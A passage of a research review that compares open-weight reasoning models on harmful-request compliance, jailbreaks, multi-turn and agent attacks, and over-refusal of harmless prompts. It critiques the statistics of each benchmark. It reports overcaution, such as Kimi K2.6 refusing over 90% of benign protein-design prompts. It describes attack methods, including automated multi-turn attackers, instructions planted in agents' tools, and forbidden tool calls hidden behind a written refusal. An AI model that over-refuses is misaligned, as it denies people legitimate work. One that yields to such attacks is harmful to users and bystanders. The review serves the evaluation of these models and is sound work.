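Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of requests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For R1, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 120, which gives a centre of 0.306 and a margin of 0.081, or roughly 22.5% to 38.7%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare events. For gpt-oss it gives a range from −0.6% to 4.0%, although a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson formula also works for the zero in the last column, where it shows that a true success rate of almost 4% is still possible after 96 failed jailbreaks.

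R1 and gpt-oss clearly differ, because the lowest plausible rate for R1 is almost four times the highest plausible rate for gpt-oss. The same is true of Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

The difference between Phi and gpt-oss is less clear. Their intervals overlap, but two rates can differ reliably even if their intervals overlap a little. By Fisher's exact test, which compares the counts directly, two equally compliant models would show a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. gpt-oss may well be safer than Phi, but this study can't establish it. If the true rates were 7.5% and 1.7%, testers would need about 200 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

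R1 and Qwen3 have identical results on plain requests, but their intervals under jailbreaks don't overlap. Someone who read only the plain results would conclude the two models are equally safe.

The average also depends on the choice of subjects. R1 complied with 15 of 20 cybercrime requests but with only 1 of the 40 on harassment and illegal activity. A benchmark covering only those last two subjects would have given R1 a rate of 2.5%, close to the overall rate for gpt-oss.

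The intervals account for chance variation in which requests the team wrote, but not for mistakes by the judge. As a partial check, the team also used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to flag answers with enough detail to help with a harmful activity. It flagged 31.9% of R1's answers, 9.5% of Phi's and 5.0% of gpt-oss's. The order stays the same, but the rate for gpt-oss triples, so the exact size of a very low rate is not very reliable.

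Phi-4-reasoning-plus learned to reason mostly by imitating another model, but it refused over 90% of the plain requests and almost all the jailbreaks. Training a model this way therefore doesn't have to make it unsafe, at least when the training data include safety examples. Phi also doesn't belong in a group with R1 and Qwen3, although comparisons of open reasoning models sometimes put it there.

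R1's results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view that developers' choices about safety training explain the differences in compliance. DeepSeek reported safety training for the original R1 and Qwen reported none for Qwen3, yet R1-0528 and Qwen3 complied with plain harmful requests at the same rate. Either reported safety work is a poor guide to how well the training works, or Qwen did more than it reported.

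Whether a model's weights are public doesn't explain the differences in compliance rates either. FlagEval warns that open-weight reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable, but the highest rate in its table, 50.0%, belongs to xAI's closed Grok-3-mini-beta. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also closed, reached 32.5% with thinking on. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rates, 1.7% to 2.5% across its three settings, compared with 3.3% to 5.8% for the company's closed GPT-5.

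### Ranking 32 models by their worst result

The FlagEval study covers few developers, and its set of 120 requests is too small to reveal much about small differences. Li and colleagues, who work at Huawei, ran a far larger test on 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used about 22,000 prompts from five datasets: AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and XSTest. Two of these include disguised versions of the requests, which cover 56 jailbreak techniques. The study took 4.6 million calls to the models.

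Each model ran locally with its recommended settings, so no filter on a company's servers could affect the result. Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safety classifier, rated each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted, because the classifier sometimes gives different verdicts on the same text.

Their ranking doesn't measure how models respond to ordinary harmful requests. They tested each model without further manipulation and under four additional attacks, took the worst result on each dataset, and averaged those five worst results:

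$$\text{score}(m) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\max_{a}\,\text{ASR}(m,d,a)$$

ASR(*m*, *d*, *a*) is the attack success rate of model *m* on dataset *d* under attack *a*. Suppose a model complies with 1% of the requests on every dataset under four of the five conditions, and with 60% under the fifth. Its score is the highest rate, 60%, rather than the average of 12.8%. This is a sensible measure for an open-weight model, since an attacker with the weights can try every method and keep the one that works. It is a poor guide to how the model behaves in normal use.

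The attack success rate for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B rose from 0.6% on plain requests to 96.5% under the strongest attack. The model is among the worst in the ranking, but testing with plain requests alone could have made it look like one of the safest.

The safest model was gpt-oss-20b, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. By family, gpt-oss came first, followed by Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The three worst families were Seed-OSS, the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and a 2023 Mistral release. The testers worked for Huawei, but its openPangu model did worse than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was more than a year older.

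The Alibaba model in second place shows that safety doesn't divide neatly between OpenAI's open models and those from Chinese companies. The judge also comes from Alibaba, which could have biased the result, but the FlagEval team used a different judge and different prompts and also found low rates for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, at 5.8% on harmful requests and 4.2% on jailbreaks. The original Qwen3-235B had rates of 30.0% and 63.5% in the same test, so a result for one Qwen model can't be generalized to the company's other models.

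The order of the top three models means less than it seems to, because they weren't all tested under the same number of attack conditions. Li and colleagues tested both gpt-oss models with reasoning on and with it suppressed, and counted the worse result. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking has only one mode, so it faced half as many conditions. Adding conditions can't improve a model's worst result, so gpt-oss-120b might have ranked ahead of Qwen3-Next if both had faced the same number.

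Scoring the chain of thought, which OpenAI did not train for safety, probably also hurt gpt-oss's results. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard sometimes flags gpt-oss-20b's responses as unsafe even when the model has plainly refused, but gpt-oss-20b still came first.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps between model families in the ranking reflect how much each institution invested in safety research and how mature its training methods are. That fits the choice explanation and may be right, but they didn't measure investment and instead inferred it from the results it is supposed to explain. They also conclude from the ranking that reasoning and self-reflection make models safer, because the top three are all reasoning models.

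The R1 distillations at the bottom of the ranking are also reasoning models, which is a problem for that second conclusion. Reasoning models appear at both ends, so a long chain of thought doesn't by itself determine a model's rank. This also counts against the strong erosion explanation, but not against the repair explanation.

### Figures for QwQ and Kimi

There is less evidence on QwQ-32B and the first Kimi K2 models. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reports a test by Holistic AI, which sells AI governance tools, that used about 300 prompts per model.

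| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 (thinking) | Over 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B Instruct | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 | 81% | 42% |

QwQ's rate of compliance with harmful requests can't be calculated from the 87% figure, because the prompts included an unknown number of neutral ones, which any model can answer safely. The jailbreak figures are more informative. Jailbreaks succeeded against QwQ about two-thirds of the time, similar to the original Qwen3's 63.5% in the FlagEval test.

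The Kimi model in this test is an update of the original chat version of K2, which doesn't produce a long chain of thought. It had the lowest rate of safe responses of the five, so a model can be weak at refusing harmful requests even without long reasoning. MiniMax M2, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, did about as well as the American commercial models in the test.

The test's results are also easy to attribute to the wrong model. Kerravala writes that Holistic AI looked at DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, but the published scores are for DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, QwQ and a vision model from the Qwen3 family. Anyone who cites the article for R1's safety is citing a different model's result. The name "Kimi-thinking" in *SafeRBench* could cause a similar mistake, since it refers to the older k1.5, not K2 Thinking.

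### Newer comparisons from 2026

The most detailed recent comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026). The American company Reflection tests its own open-weight model, Beam, alongside gpt-oss-120b and newer models from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it has a stake in the outcome.

People wrote all the conversations, 100 for each of 15 kinds of harm. In each set of 100, 60 have a single request and 40 have several turns. In about half of all the conversations, the user tries to get around the model's refusals. Reflection ran each conversation three times at high reasoning effort. It checked the judge on 600 responses, each labelled by three people, and the judge agreed with the majority label on 91.5% of them.

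The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused or redirected to something safe, averaged over the kinds of harm with equal weight. Averaging Beam's scores this way gives 88.9%, which matches Reflection's headline figure.

| Model | Refused or redirected |
|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 76.2% (14 of 15 kinds of harm) |
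| Kimi K3 | 74.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8% |

At least 1,050 of the conversations contain a harmful request, so the margin of error is two to three percentage points. Running each conversation three times doesn't reduce it much, because each run uses the same requests. For requests like these, the gap of about nine points between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 is therefore too large to be due to chance, but the gap of about two points between the two Kimi models may be. gpt-oss-120b did better than Kimi K3 on every kind of harm except self-harm and suicide.

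Beam's first place deserves some scepticism because Reflection trained Beam with a judge and scoring rule similar to those in this test, and used the test to guide development decisions. Neither applies to the other developers' models, so the test compares gpt-oss with Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek more reliably than it compares any of them with Beam.

gpt-oss-120b failed to refuse or redirect 15.9% of the harmful requests here, compared with 1.7% in the FlagEval test. The weights hadn't changed. Reflection's requests were more often ambiguous or manipulative, and its rule counts any attempt at an answer as a failure, even one that leaves out the dangerous details. A compliance rate therefore belongs to a model and a test together. Putting 15.9% for gpt-oss from one study next to 7.5% for Phi from another would reverse the order that the FlagEval team found when it tested both.

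Another November report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), gives refusal rates for newer models acting as agents. K2-Horizon is a model family unrelated to Kimi K2. Of 194 direct malicious requests, Kimi K3 refused 69.6% outright and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused 58.8%. Reflection also found Kimi K3 safer than DeepSeek V4 Flash, but by a much wider margin.

Results for a single subject can vary far more between benchmarks, so one result alone can be misleading. Reflection ran 398 high-risk biology requests from the BioTIER benchmark, and gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3% of them. Apart from Beam and Muse Glimmer, every other model refused 35.9% or fewer, including Kimi K2.6. But in *RefusalBench* (2026), which also uses biology prompts, Kimi K2.6 refused about 95%, the most of any model, while DeepSeek-R1 refused fewer than 1%. Many of those prompts describe legitimate research, so a high refusal rate isn't necessarily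 good. The two teams may also have accessed Kimi through different services, some of which add their own filters.

In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research group FAR.AI found that Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In Reflection's test, Kimi K3 didn't refuse or redirect roughly 25% of harmful requests. Moonshot may have greatly improved its model within a few months, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because FAR.AI's requests were direct and about extreme harms, while many of Reflection's were ambiguous and about everything from fraud to copyright. Measuring the improvement would require giving both versions the same requests, with the same settings and the same judge.

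## Measuring refusal of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on every test in the previous section, so a comparison also needs the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Most models answer nearly all everyday questions, so testers mostly use harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process.

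### How testers build the prompts

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote the 250 safe prompts in *XSTest* by hand, using ten types of prompt with words that often appear in dangerous requests. They then changed the prompts slightly to make 200 unsafe counterparts. A question about killing a Python process might become one about killing a neighbour. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill". XSTest no longer distinguishes well between models, and a Stanford catalogue with results for 81 models marks it as saturated.

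OR-Bench is much larger because Cui and colleagues automated the writing. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one to be harmless while still looking harmful. A panel of other models filtered out any that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a hard subset of about 1,300 that several strong models had refused.

Automation let some errors into OR-Bench. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *DDOR* that many of its supposedly harmless prompts are harmful. One prompt in the hard subset asks how to make illicit funds look legitimate in financial records. A model that correctly refuses it is scored as over-refusing.

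Zhou and colleagues also looked for the words that trigger a refusal. Their program deletes part of a refused prompt and sends the rest to the model again. If the model still refuses, the program keeps the shorter version and continues cutting until removing any remaining piece would get an answer. In their Python example, only "kill" is left, and the model answers once "terminate" replaces it. Rewriting only the trigger phrases reduced over-refusal by 69% on average, so many of these refusals depend more on wording than on what the user wants.

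Names of social groups can also make models refuse harmless prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models. On one set of prompts about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

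The over-refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia, 4.2% of those in XSTest and 11.1% of those in OR-Bench. The hard subset of OR-Bench gives even higher rates because its builders chose prompts that models refuse. A high rate there doesn't mean a model refuses a similar share of what people ask it in practice.

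Responses to harmless requests are easier to score than responses to harmful ones. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models from different developers score the same responses, the judges agreed closely on over-refusal but often disagreed on harmful compliance. The demonstration version of *OR-Bench* searches responses for refusal phrases, which is cheaper than using a judge model but could count a full answer as a refusal if it opens with a warning.

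### Combining the two rates

The simplest combined measure, which statisticians call Youden's *J*, subtracts one refusal rate from the other:

$$J = h - b$$

Here *h* is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and *b* is the share of harmless requests it refuses. A perfect model has a *J* of 1. The table shows three invented models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *J* |
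|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Blanket | 98 | 96 | 0.02 |
| Selective | 90 | 8 | 0.82 |

The permissive and blanket models behave in opposite ways, but both have a *J* near zero because neither distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused at random would also score about zero, whatever its refusal rate. If the test had included only harmful requests, the blanket model would have come first.

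*J* has a standard error, like any measured rate:

$$\text{SE}(J) = \sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n_h}+\frac{b(1-b)}{n_b}}$$

The two *n*s are the numbers of harmful and harmless requests. For the selective model, the formula gives 0.04, so its *J* is 0.82, plus or minus about 0.08.

*J* also gives the two kinds of error equal weight. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has a *J* of 0.6, and so does one that refuses every harmful request and 40% of harmless ones. A novelist would probably choose the first model, while someone worried about biological weapons would choose the second. Testers should publish both rates next to *J* so that readers can weigh the errors themselves.

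Some studies instead report an F1 score, which is harder to interpret because it depends on the proportion of harmful requests in the test set. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) computes F1 on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 500 ordinary harmless ones. A model that refused all of them would get an F1 of 0.56, although its *J* would be zero. Its F1 would be higher if the proportion of harmful requests were larger.

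A developer can evidently reduce either a model's refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal) or its compliance with harmful ones without increasing the other. Cui and colleagues found that the safer models in their test over-refused more, but across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, over-refusal and harmful compliance had almost no correlation (−0.03). On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 0.2% of toxic ones. The corresponding rates for Airavata, an Indian model, were 40.7% and 11.7%.

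The same study reports 0.3% and 29.7% for a model it calls DeepSeek-R1-7B. This must be one of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, because the full R1 has 671 billion parameters. The figures are therefore little evidence of how R1 itself behaves.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.6 in RefusalBench

Some real models closely resemble the permissive and blanket models. Weidener and four colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence built *RefusalBench* to find out which models biologists can rely on for automated protein design, where a single refusal can stop a whole chain of steps.

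The 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, and the prompts in each group ask for the same kind of design work on different proteins. The benign prompt names a human protein with no security concerns. The borderline prompt names a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as tuberculosis. The dual-use prompt names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The team sent each prompt to each of 19 models five times. A panel of judge models classified the responses, and no judge assessed a model from its own developer.

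Another fifteen prompts ask for help in making something more harmful and have no medical or defensive purpose. The team expects any well-trained model to refuse at least 95% of these. The table gives one *J* comparing the dual-use prompts with the benign prompts, and another comparing the fifteen clearly harmful prompts with the benign prompts.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly harmful refused | *J*, dual-use | *J*, clearly harmful |
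|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the prompts overall, which would put it first in a ranking by refusals alone, but it also refused over 90% of requests for work on ordinary human proteins. R1 refused almost none of the 141 prompts. Measured against the clearly harmful requests, both models have a *J* of roughly 0.1.

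This benchmark has two versions of *J*, so anyone quoting a value needs to say which one it is. The paper's main analysis uses the dual-use version, but the *RefusalBench* website ranks models by the other and describes it as the paper's headline measure. The dual-use version is hard to interpret because it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though some of these requests have a legitimate purpose. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein might be useful as an antidote. The other version avoids this problem but relies on only fifteen prompts.

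R1's *J* of 0.14 is also uncertain. It is based on 11 refusals in 75 responses, and the scoring program for those fifteen prompts counted empty responses as refusals. Elsewhere the paper reports that R1 refused 11.9% of benign prompts, apparently because that figure includes empty, cut-off and off-topic responses. Subtracting 11.9% instead of 0.4% would reduce R1's *J* to about 0.03. R1 barely distinguishes the two kinds of request either way, but the difference between its score and Kimi's is not meaningful.

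In 36% of its answers to the dual-use prompts, R1 left something out or added explicit caveats, and *J* counts these answers as full compliance. R1's refusal rate also varied by at least 27 percentage points when the team retested it and four other models with different system messages. For the models not made by Anthropic, most of the variation came from an instruction to refuse when in doubt. A business could add that instruction to R1's system message, but someone who downloads the model to do harm won't add it.

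A model that refuses more may not be better at telling dual-use requests from benign ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6% between the two versions, so the dual-use *J* fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

These results reflect the online services as well as the models. On the clearly harmful prompts, every refusal recorded for a Claude model came from the service's content filter. The team also tested Kimi K2.6 through an online service, so some of its refusals might not occur if someone ran the weights on their own hardware.

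### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis avoids this problem for open-weight models in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, by running them locally without a separate safety classifier. It tests closed models through their developers' own services.

The index combines five tests. FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA are the company's versions of public evaluations, and AA-Safety-Adversarial tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The company pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. The index currently covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgment. These limits make its labels easier to defend than those of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, but a model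 could do well on the index and still handle ambiguous requests badly.

The score is a refusal-weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. In the notation used for *J*, a weighted arithmetic mean would be

$$S = w\,h + (1-w)(1-b), \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With equal weights, *S* would rank models as *J* does. A larger weight on refusal raises the scores of models that refuse too much relative to those that refuse too little. With an illustrative *w* of two-thirds, the invented permissive model scores 0.34, the blanket model 0.67 and the selective model 0.91. The blanket model's lead over the permissive one comes almost entirely from the weighting. A weighted harmonic mean, which is low when either component is very low, would give them 0.01, 0.11 and 0.91.

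The weighting is reasonable for harms this serious, but it means models with similar scores can have different faults. Comparing the two rates can show whether gpt-oss ranks above a Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek model because it recognizes harm better. The company updates the leaderboard as new models come out, so any ranking taken from it needs a date.

### How often gpt-oss refuses harmless requests

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss has no over-refusal test, so the figures have to come from outside OpenAI. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on the hard subset of OR-Bench, which had 1,319 prompts in their copy. A small version of Qwen3Guard classified which responses were refusals, and its labels agreed well with those of human reviewers.

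| Model | Refused in the hard subset of OR-Bench |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.4% |
| Gemma-3-1b-it | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% |

gpt-oss-20b refused more than twice as many of these prompts as the Qwen and DeepSeek models. With this many prompts, the margin of error on each rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 40 points.

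Mislabelled prompts could explain some of the gap, since a model that is better at recognizing harm would refuse more of them. But two-fifths of the subset would have to be mislabelled to explain the whole gap, even if gpt-oss-20b refused every mislabelled prompt and the Qwen model refused none. Zhou and colleagues found many errors but don't suggest there were that many, so gpt-oss-20b probably does refuse more harmless requests of this kind.

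The three OpenAI models have the highest over-refusal rates. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise found that refusal patterns are more similar within a model family than between families, which they attribute to each developer's post-training. Over-refusal in gpt-oss may therefore reflect OpenAI's general approach more than anything specific to an open-weight release.

The 69.8% figure does not estimate how often gpt-oss-20b refuses ordinary users' requests. Zhou and colleagues also tested both models on 2,400 prompts generated by RASS, a different method for finding over-refusal. gpt-oss-20b refused only 2.2% of those, and the Qwen model refused 1.2%.

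Subtracting one of these over-refusal rates from the gpt-oss refusal rate in the *FlagEval Findings Report* would not give a valid *J* for either model, because the two studies tested different sizes of gpt-oss with unrelated prompts. The *FlagEval Findings Report* found that the larger model complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests at every level of effort. A usable *J* would require giving the same model both harmful and harmless requests in one test.

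The comparison with other reasoning models is also incomplete. The Qwen model in this test has no thinking mode, so its result doesn't show how Qwen3 behaves when it reasons at length. Zhou and colleagues didn't test R1 or Phi-4-reasoning, and RefusalBench includes R1 but neither gpt-oss nor Phi. These studies support the claim that gpt-oss-20b over-refuses difficult prompts more often than one Qwen3 model and one DeepSeek model do, but they don't provide enough evidence to rank gpt-oss, R1 and Phi-4-reasoning.

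User complaints can't show how often a model refuses harmless requests, because people seldom post about requests that it answered normally. A model with more users will also attract more complaints. Individual cases still show the problems a refusal can cause, as when commercial models wouldn't analyse malicious code for Hugging Face after the break-in. They can also suggest prompts for a proper test.

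### Whether safety training makes a model worse at reasoning

Safety training can also reduce a model's accuracy in mathematics and science, an effect that Huang and colleagues called the "safety tax" in 2025. Later work suggests that the size of the drop depends heavily on the training data and method.

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Each copy was trained on a different set of safety examples with long chains of thought, called STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1. The STAR-1 copy largely kept the original model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, but did noticeably worse on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other two copies did worse still, scoring far below the original model on reasoning.

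The copies that lost the most accuracy gained the least safety. Only STAR-1 made the model consistently safer, while the other two sets had little effect or made it slightly less safe in some categories. Poor data can therefore damage reasoning without improving safety. The benefit of good data also varies by model. STAR-1 raised the distilled model's safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised that of a small IBM model, which started out safer, by only 0.02.

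Jia and colleagues then trained the distilled model on the STAR-1 prompts by reinforcement learning, rewarding safety in both the chain of thought and the answer. In their first comparison, this raised the model's safety score and slightly raised its accuracy on AIME 2024. The fine-tuned copy had the same starting model and data source, so the training method is the most likely reason for the difference. The gain in accuracy may be chance, since the test has only 30 problems. A more cautious reading is that reinforcement learning improved safety without a visible loss in mathematics.

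The experiment doesn't show whether the model refuses harmless requests, though. AIR-Bench, one of the two safety benchmarks that Jia and colleagues used, only measures how often the model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The reasoning benchmarks wouldn't reveal over-refusal either, because a model can solve equations and still refuse a question about killing a Python process. This happened in Qwen's experiment with Qwen3-4B, described earlier, when the reward covered only safety.

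Supervised fine-tuning can also cause over-refusal. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, training with R2D made models refuse most harmful requests, but they also refused many more harmless ones. SafeChain lowered refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones. The paper's new method trains a model to make the safety decision before it begins its chain of thought. This achieved a better balance on every model tested, though it still caused some needless refusals.

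It is unknown whether safety training made gpt-oss less accurate. To show this, OpenAI would have to publish mathematics and science scores for the version trained to reason but not yet trained for safety, along with how often that version and the released one refuse harmless requests.

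## Testing whether refusals hold in long conversations and when models use tools

Most of the tests described so far score a model's reply to a single message. People also hold long conversations with open models or connect them to tools, which are functions a model can call to read a file, send an email or make a payment. A model that carries out tasks with tools is called an agent. gpt-oss usually refuses more single messages than other open models, but that doesn't guarantee it will still refuse after ten messages or when it can use tools.

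### Conversations of several turns

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and then ran conversations that averaged five to ten turns. An older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the attack messages in these conversations and adapted them to the replies. The attacks covered 96 harmful goals and used five strategies. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also used to classify whether each attack had worked.

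| Model | Attack success, single prompts | Attack success, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |

gpt-oss-20b kept its lead over the Qwen and DeepSeek models, although attackers still succeeded in about two conversations out of five. Only Gemma did better, and with 1 billion parameters it may sometimes have been unable to give the help rather than unwilling. Phi-4 tied with gpt-oss on single prompts but did worse in conversations. This is the original Phi-4, not Phi-4-reasoning.

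The 14.5-point gap between gpt-oss and Phi-4 is probably too large to be due to chance, but Chang and colleagues don't make clear how many conversations each model had. They report 499 "across all models". If each model had 499, the gap is far too large for chance. If 499 is the total, each model had about 62, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The first reading is more likely, because 96 goals and five strategies already make 480 combinations. The gap between gpt-oss and Qwen3 is too large for chance under either reading.

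Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to developers' priorities. They say Alibaba and Meta concentrated on capability and left safety measures to whoever builds on their models, while OpenAI and Google put more effort into safety. The order of the models broadly fits this version of the choice explanation. But Chang and colleagues inferred the priorities from the developers' documents, and Alibaba's barely mention safety. Meta also complicates this explanation, because they list it among the developers that reported steps against malicious fine-tuning, yet attacks on its model succeeded in 87% of conversations.

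Cisco also sells AI security products. The testing tool is part of one of them, AI Defense, according to Cisco's own summary. In the study, Cisco urges organizations to adopt such products. It therefore has a reason to publish alarming rates, but no obvious reason to favour gpt-oss over Qwen3.

These rates, too, depend heavily on the test. When Cisco tested gpt-oss again in 2026, attacks succeeded in 79.59% of conversations with gpt-oss-20b and 61.22% with gpt-oss-120b. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was twice its earlier one. All four rates in the new test are multiples of 1/98, which suggests 98 conversations per model. The 95% interval for gpt-oss-20b would then be about 71% to 86%, so chance can't explain the increase. The retest didn't include Qwen3, so it doesn't show whether attacks still succeed less often against gpt-oss-20b than against Qwen3.

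Closed models have the same weakness. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cisco's later study of 15 closed models found attack success rates of 7.9% to 88.3% in multi-turn conversations, and that the models ranked differently on single prompts.

### The same request with and without tools

The cleanest way to test whether refusals carry over to tool use is to send a model the same request with and without tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, using eight open-weight models and the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents. They changed only the instructions and tools that accompanied each request. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

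| Model | Chat only | Tools available, told to reply in words | Tools available, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |

gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate was three points higher than Qwen3-32B's in chat and 50 points higher when the instructions told the models to act. gpt-oss refused less often when told to act than it did in chat, but Qwen3's refusal rate fell much further, which a chat test alone would not have shown.

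Two features of the method may exaggerate that advantage. Rodríguez and colleagues turned thinking mode off where they could, which is possible for Qwen3 but not for gpt-oss, so gpt-oss could still reason before acting. They also detected compliance by looking for calls to the relevant tools, so a model that tried to comply but produced no usable call presumably counted as refusing.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar failure in another Qwen3 model, Qwen3-14B. It refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, but when given tools and a matching request, it made an unsafe tool call in 52% of the cases it had refused. The rates for the four other models ranged from 10% to 29%. The team reworded the requests to mention the tools, so this comparison is less strict than Rodríguez and colleagues'. It also doesn't include gpt-oss.

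OpenAI's models don't always do better than other developers' models when they have tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models manipulative requests for protected records and similar data. With an ordinary system message, the closed GPT-5.2 made no forbidden tool calls in 31% of runs, about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 30%. The rate was 21% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of Claude's lead came from using tools less often. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

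GPT-5.2 sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in its written reply. A tester who reads only the reply would score that run as safe, so agent tests need to check actions.

### The DecodingTrust-Agent results

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) is the largest of these agent tests to include gpt-oss. It simulates more than 50 services and systems, such as Gmail, PayPal and Windows, and groups its tasks into 14 domains. In 1,878 direct tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In 1,998 indirect tasks, the user's request is harmless, but an attacker has planted instructions in material or tools the agent uses. Another 2,806 harmless tasks measure how capable the agent is.

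An attack counts as successful only if the agent fully achieves the harmful goal. A program checks this from the final state of the simulated system, for instance whether a payment went through. This avoids the errors of a judge model, but an agent that agrees to the harmful task and then fails at it scores the same as one that refuses.

The most striking results for gpt-oss-120b are in one domain, managing files on a Linux system, where it carried out 70.0% of direct tasks and 32.8% of indirect ones. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for that domain and the figure in brackets is for all 14 domains. The framework is the software that connects a model to its tools.

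| Model and framework | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI Agents SDK | 70.0% (46.5%) | 32.8% (28.5%) | 61.7% (36.2%) |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 83.6% (58.8%) | 44.3% (46.7%) | 80.0% (80.5%) |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 84.0% (51.0%) | 37.5% (40.0%) | 85.7% (85.3%) |
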